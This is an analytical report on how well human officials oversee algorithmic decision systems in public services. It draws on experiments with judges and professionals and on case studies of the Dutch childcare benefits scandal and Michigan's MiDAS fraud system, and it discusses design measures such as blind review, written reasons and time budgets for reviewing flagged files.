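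The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the system was biased. If they had recognised and corrected the discrimination, they should have followed the biased system less often.

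The Commission described this result in two different ways. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) instead stressed that they were equally likely to follow fair and unfair systems. Both can be true. If each decision was a choice between two candidates, someone who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time, so 55% agreement would indicate only a weak influence. The participants seem to have failed as overseers mainly because they followed their own preferences, not because they obeyed the machine.

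The fair system reduced gender bias in the final choices, though participants' own biases still affected those choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness. Officials have different duties, but they too may have targets that compete with fair treatment, such as the amount of fraud they detect.

### Judges who receive risk scores

Experiments with hypothetical consequences can only suggest what officials do when someone may lose their liberty or income. The best field evidence concerns American judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Its literature search was not exhaustive, and most of the studies are from the United States.

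The first randomised field trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, in 1,891 cases. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they might have made most of those decisions anyway, so only a comparison with judges who did not receive it can measure its influence. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they misjudged who would reoffend, in either direction.

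Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, and the influence of the tool's recommendations fell over time. One would expect the opposite if judges had gradually come to rely on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in the field evidence that judges use the scores as a shortcut.

Frequent overrides are not necessarily good ones, however, because an override can introduce bias as well as remove it. In the Virginia study, judges were more likely to depart from the tool in favour of people with certain characteristics, such as being employed. Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice would imply.

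Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 bail judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose charges involved violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful judges used it well. This explanation is tentative because the study covered so few judges.

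Other field evidence shows a stronger effect. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, those that could have gone either way. This is consistent with the modest average effects found elsewhere, because a tool can change many close decisions without changing the clear ones. Albright also distinguishes the prediction from the recommendation attached to it. The benefits official may respond differently to a screen that shows 0.83 than to one that shows "refuse", even if the same model produced both.

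Judges also differ from most officials in ways that make overriding a recommendation easier. They can hear from both parties, and nobody above them can tell them how to decide the case. A benefits official may have neither advantage.

### A Polish job centre and an American child-welfare hotline

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on a questionnaire. The profile determined what help a person could receive. Staff could change the profile, but according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Staff had little time to think about the profile, feared how their supervisors would react to a change, and tended to regard the computer as objective.

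In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. A machine-learning system shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to calculate some scores from incorrect data. In a study published in 2020, researchers worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the system when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

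The Allegheny study is the best evidence here against the view that officials in charge of a machine-learning system have no real control. The screeners had information from the call and could look at records about the family, which gave them independent grounds to doubt the score. The study does not show that they caught every error, and a fault in the data may be easier to notice than a bias that affects all similar families in the same way.

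### What an override rate can show

The *override rate* is the share of outputs that officials depart from. It is easy to count, but it means little unless one also knows how often the system was wrong. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 90 of them right. Four officials handle the same 100 cases:

| Official | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Correct final decisions |
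|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5% | 95 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5% | 85 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 90 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 30% | 80 |

An official's override rate measures neither accuracy nor effort. Officials A and B have the same override rate, but A improves on the system's decisions and B makes them worse. C accepts every recommendation and still gets more cases right than D, who catches every error but also overrides correct recommendations. D may nevertheless have examined the files more carefully than anyone else, since accuracy and effort are different things.

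A careful official might confirm every output of a well-tested rule-based system because every output is right. But 495 of the 585 flags from the city's fraud model are wrong. If officials treated each flag as a recommendation to refuse and overrode 5% of them, they would spare at most 29 of those 495 people, and at least 466 would wrongly lose their benefit.

The Polish rate is suspicious for a similar reason. If staff had corrected every wrong profile, the program would have had to be right more than 99% of the time, which is hard to believe of a questionnaire that tries to measure someone's distance from the job market. But the figure does not prove that staff never used their judgement. A clerk who thinks a profile is wrong can enter a different answer and have the program recalculate it, and the records will then show a profile that nobody changed.

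A high override rate can mean that officials are correcting errors, acting on prejudice or ignoring the system altogether. The judges who followed the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time clearly felt free to disagree with it, which is relevant to whether they were really involved in the decisions. But their disagreement did not measurably improve the results.

### Why people follow wrong advice

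Low override rates can have several causes, which are easy to confuse because they lead to the same decision. Officials will confirm the output whether they trust the machine, lack the time to check it or fear the consequences of disagreeing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions. This supports the usual explanation of automation bias, that people trust the machine. But the Dutch experiments, including the one with civil servants, found no greater deference to algorithms than to human experts. Part of what looks like trust in machines may be a general willingness to accept advice that seems competent.

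**Lack of time**

In the same experiment, participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Officials face a similar difference in effort when they can confirm an output with one click but must fill in a form to change it.

The figure of 12 seconds that Marchetti gives for border officers appears to come from "Twelve Seconds to Decide", a booklet that Frontex published in 2014. There it describes the ordinary first check, in which an officer looks at a traveller and their documents and decides whether anything seems wrong. It does not measure how long officers spend on people whom an algorithm has flagged. An officer with doubts can send a traveller to a second, slower check. The figure shows how little time an officer has to question a flag at the first desk, but it does not show that officers have only 12 seconds for the whole decision.

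People can also follow wrong advice when they are not rushed. In the chatbot experiment, wrong suggestions misled caseworkers even though those with suggestions spent about as long on a question (a median of about 37 seconds) as those without (about 38). More time would therefore not be enough if officials had nothing to check the output against.

Officials may follow a recommendation because they fear having to justify departing from it. A judge who releases a defendant may face public anger if that person commits a violent crime. Albright's results fit the idea that a lenient recommendation gives the judge a defence, since the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. An official who departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong does not have that defence.

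An online bail experiment gives some support to the idea that such incentives matter. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) found that paying participants to predict correctly did not make them more responsive to the machine's advice, but paying them to follow it did. Participants generally took little notice of the advice, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. An office that praises staff for consistency with the system, or asks for an explanation only when they disagree, may create a similar incentive without intending to.

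Under Article 14(2) of Law 132, the Italian official is solely responsible for the decision, and following the system's recommendation does not legally reduce that responsibility. Whether this encourages officials to check carefully depends on office practice. If a superior questions every override but no confirmations, following the system remains the safer choice for the official.

The caseworkers in the chatbot experiment had little basis for rejecting a suggestion, because they had only the question, the suggestion and what they remembered of the rules. The Allegheny screeners also had the call and the family's records. The two groups did different jobs, so the comparison cannot prove that the extra information made the difference, but it fits the pattern among bail judges, the better of whom seemed to make good use of facts the algorithm had not considered.

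## Two public systems in which human review did not stop mass errors

Like the Allegheny screeners, officials in two larger systems had files to read and the power to decide, yet both systems wrongly took money from large numbers of people. The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning system to choose which benefit claims its staff would examine. Michigan's unemployment agency used fixed rules to accuse people of fraud, usually without any official taking part.

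### How the Dutch model chose files

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit in July 2020, when the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its investigation, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The benefits service, then part of the tax authority, paid in advance and checked later, so a parent who made a mistake could have to repay a year's benefits. From 2011, political choices pushed the service towards fighting fraud. The pressure grew when it emerged that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

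The service began using its risk model in April 2013. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how staff built it. They started with a list of possible indicators and a set of applications that officials had already checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. They kept the indicators that helped separate the two groups. The model set thresholds, such as a distance of 10 kilometres between home and nursery, and gave more weight to indicators that separated the groups more clearly.

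The childcare indicators included income, existing benefit debts, the type of childcare, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and whether they had Dutch nationality. Another indicator, a small personal contribution to the childcare bill, often weighed heavily because officials had found more errors among parents who paid little themselves.

Each month, before payments went out, every pending application got a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. In principle, officials examined every childcare application above 0.8, then as many of the next highest as staffing allowed.

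Staff retrained the model on new examples, including some they had picked at random and the applications the model had selected. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the model self-learning. But the investigators obtained eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019, each listing the indicators and their points, which suggests that the model stayed fixed between updates.

### What the Dutch officials knew and did

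The officials who received the files did not know a file's score or why it had been selected. They compared each application with the legal requirements, asked for documents if something seemed wrong, and approved, changed or stopped the benefit. The model never formally decided a claim. New applicants were not paid until the official decided, which sometimes took months, and people who had asked for an increase kept receiving the old amount in the meantime.

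Until the end of 2019, the service applied the law strictly. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), officials could stop and reclaim childcare benefit if information was missing or if the parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid. For example, if a parent received €10,000 in benefit but paid only €900 of a required €1,000 contribution, the official could reclaim the whole €10,000, while a proportionate correction would have been about €100.

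The service also lost documents that parents had sent, and then wrongly cut their benefit. Many families fell into debt, and some had their children placed in foster care. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The Eerste Kamer's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) contains the fullest evidence on the officials' work. The benefits service conducted the study, and two outside professors checked the method. Between 2013 and 2019 the model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of cases.

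This figure is weak evidence that the model was good at finding errors, or that officials approved whatever it flagged. Officials left the benefit unreduced in at least 30% of cases, so they did not cut it every time the model flagged someone. And if a missing document counts as an error, a high error rate also reflects how strict the rules were and how well the service kept track of its post.

The law required the service to send a reminder before stopping a benefit over missing information. In the study's sample of 600 childcare files that the model had selected, 221 parents sent no reply or an incomplete one. The service reminded only 71 of them. In some procedures it stopped the benefit in the same letter as the reminder.

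### Nationality in the model

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the service had broken data protection law in three ways. It kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. It also used nationality as an indicator in the risk model and to search for organised fraud. The authority held that both uses of nationality were also discriminatory, and it later fined the finance minister.

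Lacking Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score but could not lead to selection by itself. The indicator lost influence over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Staff removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Retraining had therefore corrected the weight, but only after five years of use. The authority's objection did not depend on how well the indicator predicted errors.

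Removing it probably changed few selections. In its 2022 letter, the ministry reported that people who were single, had low incomes or lacked Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. A selected person who had scored differently on any one characteristic would probably still have been in the highest risk group. The ministry also found that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality, although its stated purpose was to show how long someone had been in the country.

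### How much of the harm came from the model

The model had probably never selected most of the parents whom the state later recognised as victims, though popular accounts often blame the scandal on a discriminatory algorithm. The model did determine who faced a check, and it concentrated those checks on poor families and people without Dutch nationality.

By January 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected were recognised victims. In answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the government reported that it had paid just over €1.7 billion in compensation by the end of 2025, an average of about €40,400 per recognised parent. That implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents. The two counts are two years apart, so the model may have selected more than 5,500 of these parents, but the number would have to be several times higher to reach half.

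The service's study also compared the 600 childcare files with 600 that officials had checked for another reason, mainly because the benefit was large. Excluding files chosen because the parent was a recognised victim, 146 of 500 parents in the model group had been recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group. The researchers had balanced the two groups by outcome, such as whether the official had stopped or reduced the benefit. Among parents with similar outcomes, then, the share recognised as victims was almost the same regardless of how their files had been selected.

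In the comparison group, the service sent even fewer reminders, to 14 of the 197 parents whose replies were missing or incomplete. The study found no sign that officials treated people more harshly because the model had selected them. It did not reassess whether individual decisions were right, and its sample cannot show how many people would not have been checked at all under a fairer selection method.

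The service could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could prevent them from getting a personal repayment plan. It gave this label to 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare applicants selected by the model, or 12%, but to only 1% of the selected rent-benefit applicants. During some periods, the service applied the label whenever a debt exceeded a certain amount. Childcare debts were often larger, which may explain the difference. Under this fixed rule, which anyone could have read, the service inferred a parent's state of mind from the size of a debt.

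Other parents came under suspicion through group investigations, in which a special team examined whole nurseries or childminding agencies for organised fraud. The team sometimes looked up the parents' risk scores, but the tax authority maintained that it did not use them to choose cases. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that an official advisory committee found the service had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the service, wrote an internal memo arguing that it had acted wrongly in one group investigation and should compensate the parents, but the service did not follow her advice.

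### Dutch compensation up to December 2026

The state had assessed all of the more than 69,000 compensation applications by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000.

Many people are still waiting to be compensated for further losses. Palmen, now the state secretary responsible for the recovery operation, told parliament in September 2026 that the government could miss its end-of-2027 target for making an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation. The foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In the same month, EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the files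 of children taken into care would not be reassessed for now, despite an earlier promise.

In a case brought by the children of one affected parent, the district court in The Hague held the state liable on 25 November 2026 for the harm they had suffered (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The ruling concerns one family, but other children may now try to rely on it. Three members of parliament questioned the government about it the following week.

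The recovery operation may also have made mass errors, this time in people's favour. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. No risk model had selected these parents for payment, and if NRC's figure is right, nearly half of all recognised parents should not have qualified. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the mistakes delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not reclaiming the money.

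### How Michigan turned mismatches into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, handled unemployment benefit claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. It made automatic fraud decisions from October 2013 until August 2015. It followed rules that people had written and was not trained on past cases.

In a reply to auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that when it received conflicting information about an important fact, MiDAS could stop payment and open an issue on the claim, which then established the overpayment and any fraud penalty. MiDAS also sent the claimant a questionnaire to resolve the conflict and find out whether they had intentionally misled the agency.

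A conflict could arise even when everyone had told the truth. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that the system spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks of that quarter. Suppose someone earns $900 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and correctly reports no income for the remaining seven. The employer reports $5,400 for the quarter. Spread over 13 weeks, that is about $415 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden income in each of the seven weeks without work.

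According to the claimants, people had ten days to answer the questionnaire, and the system treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended.

Old data may have caused further mistakes. Government Technology reported that appeal decisions and internal records pointed to problems in moving data from a 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this.

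Michigan's fraud penalty was four times the disputed amount, the highest in the country. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000, including repayment of the benefit. The agency collected these debts by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. It also pursued criminal cases, and in 2017 it dropped charges against 186 people.

### Error rates with and without staff

The computer handled some cases alone, and in others it flagged suspected fraud and then referred the case to staff. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, later published a review of 62,784 cases in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The review gives the reversal rate for computer-only cases. In the table below, the rate for cases involving staff is derived from the overall total of about 44,000 reversals reported by the Associated Press (2017).

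| Who made the original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Staff, after the computer raised the case | 22,589 | about 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency had reversed 93% of an earlier batch of more than 20,000 computer-only cases. The lower final figure covers about twice as many cases.

Findings that involved staff were about half as likely to be wrong. Staff may have prevented many errors, but they may also have received cases with stronger evidence, so the difference does not measure how much they helped. Even with their involvement, the agency did not uphold nearly 10,000 findings on review. The agency was also judging its own work, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

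The agency refunded $20.8 million. Claimants also sued for damages, but the Michigan Court of Appeals dismissed their case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in July 2017. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019 and held in July 2022 that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state settled for $20 million a few months later.

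A separate agreement in 2017 had already required reforms, and staff must now review every fraud accusation. Yet in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer for claimants described still getting daily calls from people with problems like the earlier ones. This is one lawyer's experience, but it fits Green's warning that requiring human oversight can create a false sense of security around a faulty system. The state later chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS, under a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan.

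### Where people could have intervened

| Stage | Dutch childcare benefit | Michigan unemployment benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the system | Staff could see and change the indicators | Staff could see and change the rules |
| Deciding a flagged case | An official decided every case, without knowing the score or the reason for selection | No official in 40,195 of the reviewed cases; staff took part in 22,589 |
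| Hearing the affected person | A letter asking for documents, often with no reminder | A questionnaire, with ten days to reply according to claimants |
| Correcting the result afterwards | About 3,700 objections from nearly 93,000 selected applications | 4,955 cases resolved on appeal; 62,784 penalties with no appeal |
| First clear warning | Complaints from a childminding agency and a nursery | Fraud findings that failed on appeal |

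The designers had the most time and the widest powers. They could have tested either system before it affected anyone. In Michigan, a test using a few invented claimants whose correct results were known might have exposed the wage-spreading problem. The Dutch designers did evaluate their model while it was in use, but they looked at whether it worked technically, how officials handled the files and how much money the checks brought in. The ministry admits that nobody thought enough about the model's purpose or overall results until late 2019, when it had already been selecting files for more than six years.

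The Dutch officials could read the files they received and change the result. But because each official saw one application at a time, they could not see that the people whose files reached them were disproportionately poor and foreign. Knowing the score would not have shown them this, and it might have biased them. Knowing the reason for the score could have helped in another way. An official who knew that distance from the nursery had raised the score could have asked the parent about that instead of demanding a full set of papers.

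The Michigan staff could see the suspicion itself. If it came from wages spread over a quarter, they could have refuted it with a payslip or a call to the employer. Their reversal rate suggests that they often failed to do so, or that they accepted a mismatch as proof of intent.

In both systems, the affected person usually knew best what had happened, but the procedure gave them little chance to explain. A Dutch parent whose papers had gone missing looked the same on file as one who had never sent any. Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

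People who objected often won. In the Dutch sample of 600 childcare files, 67 applicants objected or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. The Michigan auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. These figures should have alarmed both agencies long before outsiders raised concerns. But few people objected, so most wrong decisions stood. An agency that counted only successful appeals could have believed that errors were rare.

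In the Netherlands, the warning came from people who could see many cases together. According to Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents, nearly all of foreign origin, lost their benefit. When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked about this in July 2017, the tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select parents for checks. The service's director acknowledged in April 2019 that these answers had been wrong or incomplete.

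### Which failures came from learning

MiDAS had no learned parameters, yet its error rate was very high. Missing reminders, unread notices, lost documents and penalties that presumed intent can occur with any kind of software, or without software. People could retrace MiDAS's rules, but this did not protect the Michigan claimants in the 40,195 cases where no official did so.

The service could have shown the Dutch officials which indicators had raised a score, because the scorecards listed each indicator and its points. The officials' ignorance of the reasons was therefore not a necessary result of machine learning. However, as with any model fitted to data, the points would not have amounted to a legal reason for cutting a benefit.

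Some problems did arise because the model learned from past cases. Its weights for being a single parent or paying a small contribution came from those cases, so nobody had to defend them as a written rule. The model could also treat groups unequally through combinations of ordinary facts, so deleting the most obviously discriminatory indicator did not make the selection fair.

Retraining could also feed officials' mistakes back into the model, as in the example of the city's fraud flags. If an official cut a parent's benefit because the service had lost a document, the application could enter the training data labelled as incorrect. The randomly selected applications reduced this risk by including people the model would not have selected, but officials judged those applications under the same strict rules. The surviving records do not show how much these mistakes distorted the scores.

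When the service began designing a replacement in 2020, it decided not to reuse the old examples. It tested the new model on 500 rent-benefit applications in 2021. The model had no learned weights and showed officials why they had received each file.

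## Organising a check that can change the outcome

The Polish job-centre staff and the Allegheny screeners could both override the computer, but they used that power very differently. So the legal power to override does little by itself to determine how officials use it. The public body also has to decide which model to buy, what officials see and when, how long they may spend on a file, and what happens to someone who disagrees.

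### The conditions for an effective check

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It argues that a person can do this only with causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Ragone's legal test for a human decision, which only partly overlaps with this list, requires understanding, critical judgment, the ability to dissent and responsibility.

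| Condition for effective oversight | What it means for the benefits official | Closest element of the legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Clearing a flagged claim actually releases the payment | Ability to dissent |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the claim, the law and the system to see that a flag is wrong | Understanding |
| Self-control | Being alert and free enough to decide and follow through | Ability to dissent, in part |
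| Fitting intentions | Wanting to get the claim right | None |
| None | Weighing the output against the facts of this claim | Critical judgment |
| None, though moral responsibility follows from the first three | Answering in law for the decision | Responsibility |

A control gives an official no causal power if using it doesn't change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. The benefits office would have the same problem if officials could click "clear this claim" but the payment stayed suspended until another department agreed.

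The oversight conditions describe what an official is able and willing to do, whereas critical judgment is something the official does in a particular case. An official could meet all the conditions and still skim one file. The conditions are therefore better suited to designing the official's job, while the legal test is better suited to examining a decision already taken.

Ragone's test does not cover motives. An official who dislikes foreigners might understand the system, study the file, depart from the output and sign for the result, all to refuse a claim that the model had passed. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective in a similar case, where a racist who supervises university admissions overrides the high rankings of applicants of colour. Italian law would have to deal with the official through other rules, such as the constitutional duty of impartiality.

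The lists also treat responsibility differently. For Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, knowledge and self-control. Law 132 makes the official solely responsible in law, even if the employer provided none of these. Sterz and colleagues warn against equating their definition with legal ones, so the two can coexist, but a public body could use the statute to blame someone who could not have prevented the mistake. Responsibility without choice may not make people more careful either. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

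### The choice of model

An interpretable model, such as a short points list, may be less accurate, but it lets the official retrace every flag. Trial results give little reason to think that retracing flags helps officials spot errors. Green cites a 2021 study in which transparency about a model made people worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, and other experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. The better argument for a readable model is that people who aren't working through a queue of files can check it. Before the city buys the system, a lawyer can read the list, see that every house move adds a point, and object.

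Freezing a model between approvals keeps the test results valid, but every update must then be tested. Marchetti wants experts to validate any such system before a public body uses it. They could come from a company other than the developer or from a specialist unit within the administration. Marchetti also considers excluding machine learning from public administration altogether, but thinks this would give up too much, because it would rule out even systems that only help to prepare decisions.

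### France's limit on self-learning systems

The French constitution now requires something close to freezing the algorithm when no official takes the decision. French law banned fully automated administrative decisions about individuals from 1978. The Defender of Rights, an independent French institution that handles complaints about public bodies, recounts in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) that the government set out in 2018 to allow public services to use them more widely. Under the new law, a public body could base an individual decision on an algorithm alone if it used no sensitive data, told the person about the algorithm and allowed an administrative appeal.

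Opponents challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. They argued that public bodies would give up their power to assess individual situations. They also pointed out that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so a body might not know which rules had produced a decision.

In decision 2018-765 of 12 June 2018, the court upheld the provision but set limits. It reasoned that a body does not give up its power when the algorithm applies rules and criteria that the body defined in advance. But the body must keep control of the processing and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The court therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the body's control and validation may not be the sole basis of an individual decision. *France*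 (2026), a chapter on French law, sets out the same duty to explain.

A fraud tool that readjusts its weights whenever an audit closes would fall under this ban. A model that learns from the same audits, but changes only after the city has tested and approved a new version, probably would not. But the court's reasoning may apply more widely than the ban. If nobody can intelligibly explain a neural network's output, the body hasn't met the duty to explain, even if the network never changes.

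According to AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, French public bodies must state on a decision that they used an algorithm and must release its rules on request. The ruling also bars a public body from relying solely on an algorithm if a legally protected secret prevents the body from disclosing how the algorithm works. The Italian Council of State was more lenient in judgment 4857 and let a supplier keep the source code of a support tool secret.

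All these limits apply only to decisions that rest *solely* on an algorithm, so a body can try to avoid them by adding an official, as it can with the German statute and Article 22 of the GDPR. The Defender of Rights notes that court rulings and research have raised doubts about what the human actually contributes when a French authority calls a decision "partially automated".

### The official's own judgment first

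To reduce anchoring, the office can hide the score until the official has read the file and entered a provisional decision. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to partly counter anchoring, although people then accept the system less readily. Green doubts most remedies but considers this one promising, citing two studies in which prompting people to think before deciding improved how they worked with algorithms.

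The method is weaker at the benefits office, where officials receive only flagged files. They already know that the model flagged each one, even if a file's score, such as 0.83, is hidden. The office could mix in files that the model had not flagged. Adding 585 of these would double the workload, but officials could no longer infer from receiving a file that it had probably been flagged. Adding 60 would take about a tenth more time and make that inference only slightly less reliable.

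A provisional decision also gives the office information that an override rate lacks. If an official enters "in order", then sees a score of 0.83 and changes the entry to "irregular", the score has influenced the decision. The office can then ask whether the official found any new evidence between the two entries.

Blind review does not correct the rules that officials apply. The Dutch officials did not know the scores of their files either, and they still stopped families' benefits over missing papers.

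### Reasons for agreeing as well as departing

To prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, some agencies, including Allegheny County's, have required written reasons and a supervisor's approval. But Sterz and colleagues warn that officials who must file a report after every override may accept an output they doubt when they can't think of a good explanation for overriding it.

The office can remove this imbalance by requiring the same short statement for both outcomes. Officials would name the fact in the file that supports their decision, such as "June payslip shows €1,600, limit is €1,500", rather than write "score confirmed". At three minutes each, statements for 585 files would take about 29 hours. Officials may start pasting in the same sentence, which would take time and add nothing. Green lists written justification among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, so the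 case for it currently rests more on argument than on trial results.

Officials may have another reason to agree with the system if their targets reward agreement. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must keep a hiring process fair but is responsible for inviting only the best candidates. An official faces a similar conflict when they must protect claimants from wrong flags and also meet a target for detected fraud. Dropping the target takes none of the official's time, although managers lose an easy measure of performance.

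### Training and the design of the job

According to Sterz and colleagues, people who see a system's errors in training can become better at recognising them later. But Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. A public body can therefore expect some improvement from training, but should not treat attendance as proof that the check works. For staff at the benefits office, the most useful thing to learn may be that about 85 of every 100 flags are wrong.

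Marchetti recommends hiring people with mathematical and computing skills. The contractor could also keep working with the official once the system is in use, to help with checks that a legally trained official can't do alone. This help costs money for as long as the system runs, so the city would have to include it in the original contract.

Even well-trained people struggle with a badly designed task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes they expected this AI to make, or to concentrate on borderline answers.

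They also liked focusing on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, so a check can be satisfying without being useful. The researchers were looking for design ideas, not comparing how many errors each approach caught.

Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI decided, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other overseers. Contact also has a practical use in a benefits office, where officials who compare files might notice that most flagged claimants are tenants.

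### What more time buys

The city's model produced 585 flags, 495 of them wrong. The time needed to review them depends on what the city expects an official to do.

| Time per file | What the official can do | Time for 585 files |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Read the application and the flag | 49 hours |
| 45 minutes | Compare the documents and call the claimant | 439 hours |
| 2 hours | Investigate fully | 1,170 hours |

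Extending each check from 5 to 45 minutes takes 390 extra hours, or two to three months of one official's work. If an hour costs the city €40, the total is €15,600, or about €32 for each wrongly flagged person. That is small compared with a lost benefit, but it is worth spending only if the official can use the time to obtain evidence.

Managers also have to keep the review at 45 minutes when a backlog builds up. If they can cut it to 5, officials will have the least time for review in the months when they are busiest and most likely to make mistakes.

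Suppose the city treats each flag as a recommendation to refuse and finds that officials override 2% of them. That is about 12 files, so at least 483 people wrongly lost their benefit even if every override was right. Officials who decided every file correctly would override 495 of the 585 recommendations, or 85%. A manager who didn't know how often the model was wrong might take an 85% override rate as a sign that staff were ignoring the model.

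If the city has only 49 hours for review, it can check fewer files, giving 45 minutes to each of 65 and paying the other 520 claims without further checks. If it picked the 65 at random, it would expect to find about 10 irregular claims and pay about 80 other irregular ones. Choosing the files with the highest scores should find more. The city would lose money on the irregular claims it paid, but no claimant would be denied a benefit because an official had no time to review the file.

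A system can also do some of this sorting. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, that answer becomes the decision. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when their choice was restricted in this way. For a public body, however, the single-answer cases would be solely automated decisions, so the city would again need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

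### A fresh decision on appeal

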